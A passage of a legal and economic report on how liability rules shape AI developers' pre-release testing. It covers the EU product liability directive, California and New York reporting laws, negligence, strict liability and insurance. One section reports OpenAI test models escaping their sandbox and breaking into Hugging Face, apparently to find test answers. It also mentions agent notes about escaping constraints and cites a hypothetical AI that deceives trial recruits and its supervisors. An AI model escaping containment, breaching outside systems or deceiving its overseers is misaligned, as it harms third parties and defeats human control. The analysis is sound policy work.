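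The European Court of Justice interpreted the equivalent defence in the 1985 directive narrowly in *Veedfald v Århus Amtskommune* (2001). A Danish hospital's pharmacy had made a defective fluid for flushing a donated kidney, and the fluid ruined the kidney before surgeons could transplant it. The hospital's owner argued that it had never put the fluid into circulation, because the fluid had not left its control, and that it treated patients free of charge. The court rejected both arguments. A developer that keeps an agent on its own servers and lets clinics use it free is in a weaker position than the hospital, since it hopes to gain customers or useful data.

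Closed trials are harder to classify. The European Commission's *Blue Guide* (2022), which explains EU product safety law, treats units that a manufacturer hands over for testing as not yet placed on the market if they are still at the manufacturing stage. The guide isn't binding and does not concern damages, but a developer that hired ten testers to try an agent on invented appointments could cite it by analogy. The argument weakens once a clinic uses the agent for real patients.

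| Type of release | Does the directive apply? |
|---|---|
| Test inside the company | Usually not |
| Closed trial with hired testers and invented data | Probably not |
| Closed trial at a working clinic | Probably |
| Free public beta | Yes |
| Paid preview | Yes |
| Open-source software from a non-commercial project | No |
| Open-source software that a company supplies commercially | Yes |

The directive's exception for open-source software, which anyone may run, study, change and share, also applies only outside commercial activity. Uploading such software to a public repository is not commercial in itself. According to the recitals, the supply becomes commercial if the developer charges a price, or takes personal data in exchange and uses it for anything beyond improving the software's security, compatibility or interoperability.

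Suppose a group of volunteers publishes a free scheduling agent, and a company builds it into a product for clinics. A patient injured by a defect in the volunteers' code can claim against the company, but not against the volunteers. The position is less clear when a large developer publishes a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, under a licence that restricts who may use them or for what. The licence may not be open-source, and the developer may be publishing the weights to win business for its paid services.

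In the United States, the *Restatement (Third) of Torts: Products Liability* covers companies that sell "or otherwise distribute" products. Under its comments, this includes businesses that give products away to promote their use. Unlike an internal test, a free public beta fits that description if the court accepts that the software is a product.

### OpenAI's models break into Hugging Face

The largest known case of harm from a model before public release occurred in July 2026. OpenAI was measuring how well its models could hack. It had switched off the filters that normally stop them from hacking and confined them to a computing environment without internet access. The models got out anyway and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, apparently because they reasoned that it might hold the answers to the test. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox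 and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reports that Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion days before OpenAI connected the intrusion to its own test. OpenAI had wanted the models to hack only inside the test, so this was a failure of alignment as well as security.

Paubox's *OpenAI says its AI agent drove Hugging Face breach* reports that the intruders reached a limited set of Hugging Face's internal datasets and several service credentials. Hugging Face found no evidence that they had tampered with the public models and datasets its customers download, but it had to investigate more than 17,000 actions. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), OpenAI's agents also got into the environment of a customer of the cloud company Modal Labs and an account at another service.

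According to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, the model mainly responsible was a research prototype that the company never intended to release. An early-stage label could not have protected OpenAI, because the prototype had no outside users to read one. Anthropic disclosed a similar problem that summer, in which one of its models gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations during tests.

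### Did OpenAI have to report it?

Neither California's SB 53 nor New York's RAISE Act exempts a developer from paying damages. Both laws regulate the largest AI developers, mainly by requiring them to publish safety information and report serious incidents. SB 53 took effect in January 2026, and the RAISE Act follows in January 2027.

California's SB 53 relaxes some duties during testing. A developer must publish a report when it deploys a new model, but giving the model to outsiders mainly so that they can develop or evaluate it does not count as deployment. A public preview probably counts as deployment, because most of its users want to get work done rather than evaluate the model. The largest developers must still explain how they manage catastrophic risks from internal use, and regularly send summaries of their assessments of those risks to the state. New York's law, as amended in 2026,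 largely follows California's.

Arnold and Llerena (2026) explain in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* that both laws define a reportable "critical safety incident" in the same way. Three of the four categories require actual harm, such as an injury, or a catastrophe that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion in damage. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls. The deception must demonstrate "materially increased catastrophic risk" and occur outside an evaluation that the developer designed to elicit it.

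KQED reports that SB 53 expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running. Arnold and Llerena read the exclusion more narrowly, and their reading fits the text better. OpenAI designed its test to elicit hacking on set tasks, not deception of OpenAI or an attack on another company. Arnold and Llerena still doubt that the incident was reportable, because it caused limited financial loss and no injury, which makes it hard to show a materially greater risk of catastrophe. OpenAI disclosed the incident publicly anyway, after Hugging Face had announced the breach.

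### The legal response

Hugging Face was the obvious plaintiff, but it did not sue. Its chief executive, Clément Delangue, asked OpenAI to publish complete records of what the models had done. He also asked for $100 million worth of computing power so that researchers could build better defences, according to TechSpot (2026). If companies in Hugging Face's position prefer cooperating to suing, courts will have few chances to decide who pays for such incidents.

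In a letter of 3 August, the Iowa Attorney General (2026) and 14 colleagues from other states told OpenAI that it might have broken consumer-protection and data-privacy laws. They pointed to earlier warning signs, including tests in which monitoring systems had been disconnected and notes an agent had left about escaping OpenAI's constraints. They asked the company to preserve its records and to stop tests of advanced hacking until it could show that it ran them safely. Iowa and seven other states sued OpenAI in October. California's attorney general opened his own investigation, according to Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026).

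A legal charity, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), filed the first lawsuit over the breach on 29 September. Lotz (2026) reports in *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack* that LASST accuses OpenAI of unfair competition and of breaking California's computer-crime law. LASST wants an injunction against further unauthorised access. It relies in part on the California statute that stops defendants from blaming an AI system's autonomy. OpenAI calls the suit "completely without merit".

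California's computer-crime law lets the owner of a computer sue. Hugging Face would meet that requirement, but LASST does not own the computers, so it has sued under the Unfair Competition Law, which requires it to show that it lost money or property itself. According to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026), LASST says its staff diverted dozens of hours to briefing regulators and the public. That may be enough, because in *California Medical Association v. Aetna* (2023) the California Supreme Court accepted staff time that a doctors' association had spent responding to an insurer's policy, as long as the work was not preparation for the lawsuit. LASST seeks no damages, so the case can't establish how much a developer owes for an escaped model.

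Anthropic has also warned that liability for autonomous AI remains an open legal question, according to Kovacs (2026) in *Anthropic Flags AI Agent Liability Risks as OpenAI Faces Hacking Lawsuit*. Courts could hardly treat a developer's risk warning as a disclaimer, since the third parties its models might harm have not agreed to it.

In Europe, the dispute is about the AI Act's exemption for testing. The European Commission's AI Office has been able to enforce the Act's rules on general-purpose models since 2 August. Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, relays a report that OpenAI and Anthropic volunteered documents about the breaches, but the AI Office found them insufficient. The Office then sent formal requests for information. On 9 October the Commission convened its scientific panel to discuss incidents in which developers had lost control of models.

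Stanciuc (2026) reports in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* that by early December the Commission was preparing formal investigations of both companies, which could open that month or in January. Officially, the Commission was still assessing their replies. Fines can reach 3 percent of yearly sales but would not compensate Hugging Face.

Some lawyers argue that Article 2(8) exempts both incidents from the Act because they happened during testing. The Commission can reasonably reply that Article 55 requires developers of the most capable models to assess and reduce systemic risks that may stem from a model's "development", as well as from its release and use. Including "development" would have little effect if everything before release were exempt. The exemption also ends once a company places a model on the market, so it may not cover GPT-5.6 Sol, which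 was involved in the Hugging Face breach and which OpenAI had begun supplying to selected partners in June. The exemption is a better defence for the prototype. The Commission could also argue that the exemption doesn't cover real-world tests, but that argument is weak because OpenAI never meant to test its models on Hugging Face.

Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute told Jahangir (2026), in *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, that several members of the European Parliament see a gap in liability law here. They worry that Europeans are not fully protected when large companies' experiments harm outsiders.

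### Which claims fit harm before release?

Product liability law is poorly suited to this case because OpenAI did not supply the prototype to anyone. Under the EU directive, OpenAI could prove that it had not placed the prototype on the market. Hugging Face could not use the directive anyway, because only individuals, not companies, can claim under it. The American rule also requires a sale or some other distribution. OpenAI did supply Sol to customers, but the harm came from OpenAI's own test, not from anything a customer received.

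Internal use could be different. If a developer in the EU lets an unreleased agent run its customer service and the agent injures someone, a court could decide that the developer has put it into service. *Veedfald* supports that view, since the hospital had used its own fluid on a patient.

A negligence claim does not require a sale. In *Home Office v Dorset Yacht* (1970), young offenders on a training exercise escaped while their supervisors slept, took a yacht and damaged another. The House of Lords held that the supervisors could owe the damaged yacht's owner a duty of care, because such damage was a very likely result of failing to control the boys. A developer testing an AI system's ability to hack similarly controls something that may do obvious kinds of damage if it gets out.

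OpenAI would have difficulty arguing that an escape was unforeseeable, since it had isolated the models to prevent one. It could say that the models used a previously unknown software flaw, but legal foreseeability depends on the kind of harm, not its exact course. The evidence on whether OpenAI took reasonable care is also unfavorable. Axios reports that a monitoring tool raised an alert on 27 June and that OpenAI's staff traced it to the agents but decided the evaluation didn't need to stop. OpenAI might reply that the decision was reasonable given what the staff knew that day.

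The type of loss would be a greater obstacle for Hugging Face. In *Southern California Gas Leak Cases* (2019), a leak from a storage site drove thousands of people from their homes, and local businesses lost customers. The California Supreme Court refused to let the businesses recover purely financial losses through a negligence claim. Hugging Face's main losses were probably also financial, such as staff time and the cost of replacing credentials, although it could argue that the intruders had interfered with its property.

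An injured person would not have this problem. Suppose the scheduling agent had escaped from an internal test and deleted the appointments of a clinic that had never signed up for it. A patient who became ill could sue the developer for negligence, and the developer would have no contract, warning or label to rely on.

**Computer-misuse law** covers Hugging Face's type of loss better. California's statute lets an owner recover the reasonable cost of checking whether an intruder altered or damaged anything, but only if the defendant "knowingly" gained or caused the access. LASST alleges that OpenAI's staff either knew or deliberately avoided knowing. The June alert gives that claim some support, but staff may have known that agents were misbehaving inside OpenAI's network without knowing that they would attack another company. LASST must still prove what OpenAI knew, despite the statute on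 AI autonomy.

Federal law is less promising. Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute told KQED that if a foreign state had deliberately done the same thing, it would probably have violated the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. The comparison shows how serious the intrusion was, but a foreign state would have intended it, and most offences under the Act require intentional or knowing access. The Act also bars civil claims for negligent software design.

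Liability for **abnormally dangerous activities** requires neither a sale nor carelessness. American courts have applied it to blasting, for example. Under another volume of the American Law Institute's *Restatement*, on physical and emotional harm, the activity must be uncommon and carry a highly significant risk of physical harm even when everyone takes reasonable care. Few companies test the hacking abilities of advanced models with the filters off, so such testing seems to meet the first condition easily.

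The second is harder. In *Indiana Harbor Belt Railroad v. American Cyanamid* (1990), a toxic chemical leaked from a railway car near Chicago. A federal appeals court refused to apply strict liability to the company that had shipped it, because careful handling could have prevented the leak and negligence law was therefore adequate. OpenAI could make the same argument if better isolation would have contained its models, but that would weaken its defence against a negligence claim. If it argued instead that no reasonable precaution would have worked, it would help show that the tests were abnormally dangerous. Hugging Face could not use this against OpenAI because it suffered no physical harm, but a physically injured patient could.

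## Which liability rules lead developers to look for failures before release?

Developers have a financial reason to look for failures before release if they must pay for all the harm those failures cause, or at least for the harm from failures that reasonable testing would have caught. They have no such reason if they are completely shielded from liability, or if they pay only for failures they already knew about. Either of the first two rules may still not work if the developer can't pay the damages, if few injured people win their cases, or if testing means losing customers to a rival.

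### Care and activity

Under Learned Hand's formula, a developer should take a precaution that costs less than the expected harm it prevents. Economists express the same idea as choosing the level of care that minimizes total cost, which *Liability for Accidents* (Shavell, 2005) gives as *x* + *p*(*x*)*h*, where *x* is spending on care, *p*(*x*) is the probability of an accident given that spending, and *h* is the harm.

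Under strict liability, a company pays for both its precautions and the accidents it causes, so it chooses the level of care that is best for society. Under negligence, a company pays for accidents only if it took less care than the courts require. If the courts require the best level, the company will take exactly that much. In theory, both rules produce the same care. But a court applying negligence has to know what the best level was and how much care the company took. If the court can't observe some kind of care, such as how hard engineers looked for faults, negligence gives the company no reason to take it.

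The choice of rule also affects how much people engage in a risky activity. Shavell (1980), in *Strict Liability versus Negligence*, gives the example of drivers who take due care but still sometimes hit pedestrians. Because they don't pay for those accidents under negligence, they take trips that aren't worth the risk, which they would skip under strict liability. Similarly, negligence gives a developer that has taken reasonable care too little reason to limit how many people get its agent, or how soon.

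Even without liability, customers could make sellers careful if they knew how risky each seller was. Diners who knew each restaurant's risk of food poisoning would avoid the dangerous ones. But if they know only the average risk, a careful restaurant can't charge more for its meals, so it has no reason to spend money on hygiene. Early-stage labels leave customers in much the same position. A clinic that reads "research preview" may realise that previews are riskier than finished products, but it can't tell a well-tested preview from an untested one, and its patients aren't the developer's customers.

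### One flaw under different rules

Suppose an agent has a 10 percent chance of containing a serious flaw, which would cause $100 million of harm. Testing costs $2 million and finds such a flaw 80 percent of the time, and a fix costs $3 million. A developer that tests therefore has an 8 percent chance of finding a flaw and a 2 percent chance of missing one. Testing and fixing cost an average of $2 million + 8% × $3 million = $2.24 million. They prevent 8% × $100 million = $8 million of expected harm, so omitting them would be negligent under Hand's formula.

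The developer compares its own expected costs, which depend on the liability rule:

| Rule | Cost without testing | Cost with testing | Does it test? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict liability | 10% × $100m = $10m | $2.24m + 2% × $100m = $4.24m | Yes |
| Full shield | $0 | $2.24m | No |
| Liability only for known flaws | $0 | $2.24m | No |
| Liability for every flaw that available tests would have found | 8% × $100m = $8m | $2.24m | Yes |
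| Strict liability, but the developer has only $15m | 10% × $15m = $1.5m | $2.24m + 2% × $15m = $2.54m | No |

The figures are invented, and they rest on several assumptions. The developer cares only about expected costs, has no insurance, and fixes every flaw it finds. Fixes always work, and tests raise no false alarms. Courts make no mistakes, everyone with a good claim sues, and testing doesn't delay the release. Flaws also cost the developer nothing in reputation or lost customers. In reality, developers test partly because customers abandon unreliable products, so some would test even with a full shield. (A shielded developer might also save the $0.24 million by leaving flaws unfixed, but it would still be cheaper not to test.)

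Under strict liability, the developer saves $5.76 million by testing, which is also what society saves. Under either a full shield or liability only for known flaws, the developer instead saves $2.24 million by not testing, while other people bear $10 million of expected harm. A developer can avoid liability for known flaws by not testing, though this rule may sound fairer than a full shield because a developer that finds a flaw must fix it or pay for the damage.

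A developer that is liable only for flaws that available tests would have found will run those tests, but it won't pay for harm from the flaws they miss. This affects whether it releases the agent at all. Suppose it expects to earn $3 million from the agent before these costs. It would lose $1.24 million under strict liability and make $0.76 million under the available-tests rule. If nobody else benefits, the agent does more harm than good, and strict liability rightly keeps it off the market. But if users also gain $2 million that the developer can't charge for, the release would produce a net benefit to society of $0.76 million, and strict liability would prevent it.

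These uncharged benefits are a main reason why Ramakrishnan, in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), prefers negligence to strict liability. His example is a chatbot that helps doctors with diagnosis and makes a plausible but wrong suggestion. If the developer had to pay every time a patient died as a result, it might withdraw a tool that saved many other patients. Weil, in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (2024), argues that governments should subsidise useful AI directly instead of letting developers impose risks on other people. Ramakrishnan answers that a general subsidy wouldn't stop a developer from blocking particular answers that are useful but risky, and that governments are unlikely to subsidise individual capabilities accurately.

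Ramakrishnan's argument is strongest for general information, where the developer can't reduce the risk without making the chatbot less helpful. It is much weaker for the clinic's scheduling agent, because keeping deleted appointments for a month wouldn't make the agent less useful. Developers may also exaggerate the benefits of their products. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) warns against assuming that developers can predict benefits accurately when their lawyers will argue that harms are unpredictable.

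### Finding out about unknown risks

The developer in the example knows that the chance of a flaw is 10 percent, but real developers often have to spend money to learn how dangerous a product is. Shavell's *Liability and the Incentive to Obtain Information about Risk* (1992) analysed whether liability encourages them to do so. According to Bajtelsmit and Thistle's *Liability, Insurance and the Incentive to Obtain Information About Risk* (2014), Shavell found that strict liability leads companies to gather the right amount of information. The company bears the whole cost of accidents, so information that would prevent them is worth as much to the company as to society.

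Shavell found that the effect of a negligence rule depends on whether courts judge only the care a company took or also its decision not to investigate. A developer saves money by staying ignorant if it is liable only for flaws it knows about, but it has to look for flaws if it is also liable for those it could have discovered.

Insurance can weaken the incentive to look for failures under both rules. Bajtelsmit and Thistle consider companies that dislike risk and don't know whether their activity is dangerous. A company that investigates may learn that it faces high costs. If it stays ignorant, it can insure against that possibility at an average price. Bajtelsmit and Thistle conclude that companies with access to insurance may investigate too little.

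Courts could also judge a product by what people learned after its release, as the New Jersey Supreme Court did in the asbestos case *Beshada*. *Should Products Liability Be Based on Hindsight?* (Ben-Shahar, 1997) examines how this affects manufacturers' incentives. In the example, a developer judged by hindsight would also pay for flaws that no test could have found, so its costs would be $10 million without testing and $4.24 million with it, as under strict liability. Testing would save it $5.76 million, the same amount as if it were liable only for flaws that available tests would have found, so judging it by hindsight gives it no extra reason to use existing tests.

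However, a hindsight rule gives the developer a reason to invent better tests. Suppose $500,000 of research would produce a test that catches half of the flaws the current one misses. The new test would prevent 1% × $100 million = $1 million of expected harm, at a cost of $530,000 including fixes. Under strict liability or a hindsight rule, the developer would gain $470,000 by doing the research. If it were liable only for flaws that available tests would have found, it would spend the $530,000 without reducing its liability.

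Weil argues for strict liability because negligence requires only well-established safety practices. Nobody yet knows how to make very capable AI systems safe, he says, so developers need a reason to discover new methods. Choi (2024), in *Negligence Liability for AI Developers*, agrees that a reasonable developer wouldn't have to use cutting-edge research. But he notes that strict liability can only draw out knowledge that developers have or can get. If they don't know any affordable way to prevent a harm, strict liability just penalises them for releasing the product. Choi acknowledges that this may still be useful if the product isn't ready for the public. Judging developers in hindsight has a similar drawback, because a company may have to pay for a decision that was sensible when it made it.

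### Do negligence suits punish developers for recording risks?

Although Ramakrishnan prefers negligence, he warns that any tort liability may discourage developers from investigating and disclosing new risks. The clinic's developer, for example, recorded its agent's destructive shortcuts, and the patient's lawyer would show that record to a jury. A developer that ran no tests would have no such record. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) describes companies and insurers that prefer lawyers to safety engineers, and investigators' findings that stay secret because they could be evidence of negligence. It cites evidence of this from cyber insurance and argues there is no reason to expect AI to be different.

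The most direct rule is to make testing part of reasonable care, so that failing to test is itself negligent. Under this rule, the developer in the example faces $8 million of expected liability if it skips the tests. But an injured person would find it hard to prove what a test that nobody ran would have found. Weil writes in Noema that under current law, developers are liable only if they omitted a well-established precaution that plaintiffs can prove would have prevented the injury.

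Suppose people injured by untested products could prove this only 25% of the time. The developer would expect to pay 25% × $8 million = $2 million, less than the $2.24 million cost of testing and fixing, so it wouldn't test. Injured people would need to win at least 28% of their cases to change its decision.

Records can raise that figure. Suppose a developer tests its agent, misses the flaw and loses half of the resulting cases because jurors read an engineer's ambiguous note as a warning. Its expected cost rises by 2% × 50% × $100 million = $1 million, to $3.24 million. Testing would then save the developer money only if people injured by untested products won more than about 41 percent of their cases.

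To address the problem of proof, Ramakrishnan proposes that a jury could infer negligence without further evidence if a model does something closely analogous to a crime or intentional wrong, or clearly falls short of the safety that people legitimately expect. A court could go further and require the developer to prove that it was careful. An agent that empties an appointment book when told to clear a backlog seems a good candidate for this treatment. The developer would then gain little by having no records, and might need good ones to defend itself.

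**An objective standard of knowledge** also helps because, as Choi notes, a developer can't plead ignorance of a common technique. The standard works well for dangers that other companies already test for, such as destructive actions by agents, but does little for new types of failure. Mukherjee and Chang argue that developers with safety logs and risk assessments have a duty to act on them. That duty could tempt a developer to keep fewer logs, unless courts also treat logging as part of reasonable care.

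Courts could also award **punitive damages for wilful ignorance**. If a company is held liable for only a fraction *q* of the harms it should pay for, Shavell suggests raising the damages for a harm *h* to *h*/*q*, so that the company's expected payment equals the harm. For instance, if people injured by untested products won one case in five, courts would have to multiply their damages by five. Shavell recommends this for companies that hide their misconduct, not for those whose harm is easy to notice. A developer that skips a test so that nobody can prove what it knew is arguably hiding its misconduct. But American courts generally require malice or recklessness for punitive damages, which may be difficult to prove because a developer trying to avoid evidence is unlikely to tell staff in writing not to run a test.

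Finally, lawmakers could **protect safety records** so that developers aren't afraid to keep them. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* recommends that governments make it easy to report incidents voluntarily and anonymously to a shared database. Other developers could then learn from a company's failure without that company supplying all the evidence against itself. A broad ban on using safety records in court would go too far, because the clinic's patient might be unable to prove that the developer knew about the deletions. Protecting the incident report but not the original test results would avoid most of that problem.

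Companies may also worry about their own safety policies, since injured people can cite them as evidence of what care was reasonable. Corporate Compliance Insights still advises companies to adopt realistic policies and carry them out. This is good advice where courts hold companies liable for failing to test, but a company that cared only about liability would have reason to ignore it where courts hold companies liable only if they are proven to have known of a danger.

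### Developers that can't pay

Economists call a company **judgment-proof** if it can't pay the full damages a court might award. A start-up with $15 million can't lose more than that, even if its agent causes $100 million of harm. As the table shows, its expected cost under strict liability is $1.5 million without testing and $2.54 million with testing. Testing reduces its chance of ruin by 8 percentage points, which saves it only 8% × $15 million = $1.2 million on average. The start-up would need more than $28 million in assets before testing would lower its expected costs.

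This calculation leaves out that money spent on testing is no longer available to pay damages. If the start-up spends $2 million on tests and misses the flaw, it has $13 million left to lose. Its expected cost is then $2.24 million + 2% × $13 million = $2.5 million, and it still won't test.

Negligence can lead somewhat poorer companies to test, because a careful company avoids liability altogether. Under strict liability, a start-up with $25 million expects to pay $2.5 million without testing and $2.24 million + 2% × $25 million = $2.74 million with it, so it doesn't test. If negligence makes an untested developer pay for every flaw but excuses one that tested, the start-up expects to pay $2.5 million without testing and $2.24 million with it, so it tests. This advantage disappears if courts excuse untested developers whenever testing would have missed the flaw anyway. With less than $22.4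 million, the start-up wouldn't test under either rule.

Ramakrishnan makes the same point about catastrophes that would bankrupt even the richest developers. Suppose one way of releasing a model carries a 1 percent risk of $1 trillion in damage, and a more profitable way carries a 1 percent risk of $5 trillion. If the developer's assets are worth less than $1 trillion, strict liability costs it the same either way, so it chooses the more dangerous release. Under negligence, it could avoid liability by choosing the safer one, if a court would consider that choice reasonable.

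A large developer may also have too little reason to test if it pays only part of the damages. In this example, a developer that shares strict liability with its customer won't test if its share is below 28 percent. Tesla's 33 percent share of the compensation in *Benavides* would have been just enough to make testing worthwhile. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) favours making developers exclusively and strictly liable, up to a limit, for a narrow set of catastrophic accidents, partly because other arrangements distort how much care they take.

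Compulsory insurance could make the start-up test, but only if the insurer can check whether it has. Without a mandate, a start-up with $15 million has little reason to buy $100 million of cover, since most of the premium would pay for losses it would never bear. If the law required full cover, an insurer that could check would charge at least $10 million for an untested agent and $2 million for a tested one. At those minimum premiums, the start-up's total costs would be $10 million without testing and $4.24 million with it, the same as a rich developer's. An insurer that couldn't check would charge the same premium either way, so the start-up would save nothing by testing.

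### Damages for near misses

Gabriel Weil, a law professor at Touro University, wants courts to make developers pay for catastrophes that their systems risked but didn't cause. He explains in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* that most of the expected harm from AI comes from disasters too large for anyone to compensate. A developer has no reason to fear a judgment that it could never pay or that no court would survive to enforce. Weil would therefore add punitive damages when a system causes a smaller harm in a way that suggests the harm could easily have been much worse.

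In Weil's example, an AI system deceives and coerces people into joining a risky drug trial and hides this from its supervisors. A hundred participants each suffer $100,000 of harm. The jury finds that deploying the system carried a 0.2 percent risk of a catastrophe costing $1 trillion. The expected cost of that risk is 0.002 × $1 trillion = $2 billion. Divided among the 100 participants, this would give each of them $20 million in punitive damages on top of the $100,000.

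In the AXRP podcast interview *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil* (2024), Weil said that, as he understood it, liability insurance usually stops at about $10 billion, which would cover roughly 1,000 deaths at the value American regulators put on a life. He suggested that courts could start by treating harms above that amount as uninsurable, and raise the threshold if a developer proved it could buy more cover. They should award more if the system created more uninsurable risk, and if preventing the accident that happened would also have made an uninsurable one less likely. On this reasoning, the clinic would receive little extra if deleting appointments was the worst its agent could do, but it might receive much more if the agent had also concealed the deletions.

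Current law makes such large punitive awards hard to win. In the drug trial example, the punitive award is 200 times the compensation, and American courts are reluctant to allow such high multiples. If Florida's cap works as Tesla argues, it would limit the award to three times the compensation, or $30 million. Weil thinks state courts or legislatures could change these rules, including the requirement of malice or recklessness.

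The jury would also have to estimate the probability of something that has never happened. Weil replies that any policy for reducing catastrophic risk relies on such an estimate, and that a jury at least knows how the system failed. He adds that juries don't have to be right every time as long as they aren't systematically biased, but nobody has shown that they would be right on average. If experts disagree about the probability by a factor of ten, the same accident could cost a developer $2 billion or $20 billion.

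Even a perfect estimate may not be enough, because a developer might take the same risk many times without a near miss that leads to a lawsuit. If only one in ten such deployments led to a lawsuit, a $2 billion award would cost the developer an average of $200 million per deployment. By Shavell's reasoning, the award would have to be $20 billion to bring that average up to $2 billion, and the developer couldn't insure that much. Weil accepts that his proposal works badly if such near misses are rare.

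Developers might also prevent the warning shots without making a catastrophe less likely. For example, a company could train the drug-trial system never to deceive recruits but leave it willing to deceive its supervisors about other things. Weil acknowledges this danger in *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk* and says the formula must give heavy weight to whether preventing the smaller harm would also reduce the uninsurable risk. That weighting would help only if courts could tell a superficial fix from a deeper one, which is difficult even for AI researchers.

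### Failures that appear only at scale

Some failures are so rare or depend so much on real users that a developer is unlikely to find them in the laboratory. Suppose the $2 million test finds the flaw only 10 percent of the time. Even under strict liability, the developer's expected cost with the test would be $2 million + 1% × $3 million + 9% × $100 million = $11.03 million, compared with $10 million without it. Skipping the test would therefore be the right decision for both the developer and society.

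A gradual release may work better. If the developer starts with 1 percent of its customers, and harm is proportional to the number of customers, the flaw would cause about $1 million of damage instead of $100 million. If the developer notices the flaw then, its expected cost is 10% × ($1 million harm + $3 million fix) = $0.4 million. Under strict liability, a gradual release would be worthwhile as long as the delay cost less than $9.6 million.

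Suppose the developer is instead liable only for flaws that available tests would have found. If it releases the untested agent to everyone at once, it expects to pay 1% × $100 million = $1 million, so it will accept much less delay. Courts could correct this by treating a gradual release as part of reasonable care. A preview limits the damage if only a few customers can use it, but not if it is open to everyone.

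Developers also have to keep looking for failures after release, and liability can discourage this. Ben-Shahar (2005), in *How Liability Distorts Incentives of Manufacturers to Recall Products*, considers a similar problem with ordinary products. A developer that finds evidence of a flaw in its logs may fear that announcing a fix will alert people the flaw has already harmed. Strict liability for those injuries doesn't remove the temptation to stay quiet, since people who never learn the cause can't sue. The EU's rule on later knowledge helps a little, because a developer that still controls its agent can't escape liability by failing to notice a discoverable flaw.

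### When rivals race

Competition can make developers skip tests that would otherwise save them money. Suppose testing delays the agent, and a rival takes customers who would have brought the developer $6 million in profit. Under strict liability, adding that loss raises the developer's cost of testing from $4.24 million to $10.24 million, slightly more than the $10 million cost of not testing. The lost profit goes to the rival, so it isn't necessarily a loss to society. If the rival's product is equally useful and no more dangerous, society would still be better off if the developer tested.

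Ramakrishnan notes that several complaints against OpenAI allege this kind of rush. The complaint in *Raine*, for example, alleges that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, brought forward the launch of GPT-4o to 13 May 2024 to beat Google's Gemini by a day. It also alleges that this squeezed months of planned safety evaluation into one week. These allegations are unproven, but they illustrate how a developer could value a very short lead more than a safety test.

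Applying the same liability rule to both rivals may not solve the problem. If one tests, the other can still gain $6 million in profit by skipping its own tests, at an extra expected cost of $5.76 million. In this case, raising damages by 5 percent would make testing worthwhile. But if the lead were worth $60 million, damages would have to be nearly eight times the harm.

Higher damages also don't affect a rival that American courts can't reach. Weil acknowledges that liability alone can't prevent developers from moving to countries with weaker rules. He suggests a treaty under which the United States, China and other countries would enforce one another's judgments, though he doubts it is feasible. He also thinks exemptions from competition law might help developers agree to slow down.

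A legal duty to test before release would deal with racing more directly than damages would, if regulators enforced it against every competitor. Nobody could gain a lead by skipping the tests, and even a start-up with few assets would have to run them. Ramakrishnan concludes that AI urgently needs regulation of this kind, with government institutions or neutral experts checking how developers investigate risks. Weil is willing to combine testing rules with liability, but wants the legislation to state that complying with them doesn't block injured people's claims. Otherwise, a developer might have little reason to look for failures that the required tests don't cover.

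## What happened in other industries when liability was raised or lifted?

In the industries economists have studied, moderate liability generally went along with more research and safer products, while very high or unpredictable liability drove some companies out of the market. No study has measured either effect for AI. Character.AI and OpenAI both added safeguards after families sued them, but both faced so much other pressure at the time that the lawsuits may not have been the reason.

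### Liability costs and research spending

In theory, liability can encourage safety work or drive products off the market. Viscusi and Moore (1993), in *Product Liability, Research and Development, and Innovation*, found signs of both effects among American manufacturers. They compared companies' expected liability costs with their research intensity, roughly the share of sales spent on research and development. Average liability costs raised research intensity by 15 percent, which would take a company from spending 2 percent of its sales on research to 2.3 percent. At very high levels, liability costs reduced research intensity.

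Liability affected research on products more than research on manufacturing processes, as we would expect if companies feared claims about dangerous designs. However, Viscusi and Moore's data cover only 1980 to 1984. Industries that make new and dangerous products may also have both high liability costs and high research spending for reasons unrelated to the law, and statistical controls only partly correct for this. More research spending also doesn't necessarily mean safer products.

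### When doctors had less to fear

Many American states have reduced doctors' liability by capping the damages that patients can recover for non-financial harm, such as pain. In *Tort Reform and Innovation*, Galasso and Luo (2017) matched these caps with patents from 1985 to 2005, using each inventor's home state, and found that the caps reduced patenting of medical instruments by about 14 percent. The fall was largest in fields where patients were most likely to sue, and they traced it mainly to inventors in the states that passed the caps.

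The study's explanation is that doctors who worry about lawsuits buy devices that make mistakes less likely. A cap reduces that worry, so doctors buy fewer of these devices and inventors have less reason to design them. The caps protected doctors, not device makers, so the study is weak evidence about shielding AI developers. It does suggest that a clinic that has to pay for its scheduling agent's mistakes will look for a safer agent, if it can tell which agents are safer.

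The 14 percent figure may overstate the loss to patients, because the caps didn't seem to affect the number of highest-quality inventions. States also chose whether to pass caps, so those that did may have differed from the others in ways that affected patenting.

### When suppliers walked away

In the 1980s, a small company called Vitek sold jaw implants that contained Teflon made by DuPont. The implants broke down inside patients, Vitek went bankrupt, and the patients sued DuPont. DuPont won nearly all of the cases, but it spent tens of millions of dollars on its defense, although each implant contained only a few cents' worth of Teflon. DuPont and other large suppliers then stopped selling materials to makers of permanent implants.

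In *When Does Product Liability Risk Chill Innovation?*, Galasso and Luo (2022) compared patents for implants with patents for other medical devices, before and after legal risk rose for suppliers of implant materials. Implant patents fell by roughly a third relative to the others. The suppliers' own patenting of polymers, which include Teflon, did not change significantly. Implants were a tiny part of the suppliers' business, so they could easily stop selling to implant makers, who had few other sources. Bad publicity about implants may also have reduced demand, in which case the suppliers' withdrawal caused less of the fall in patents than the comparison suggests.

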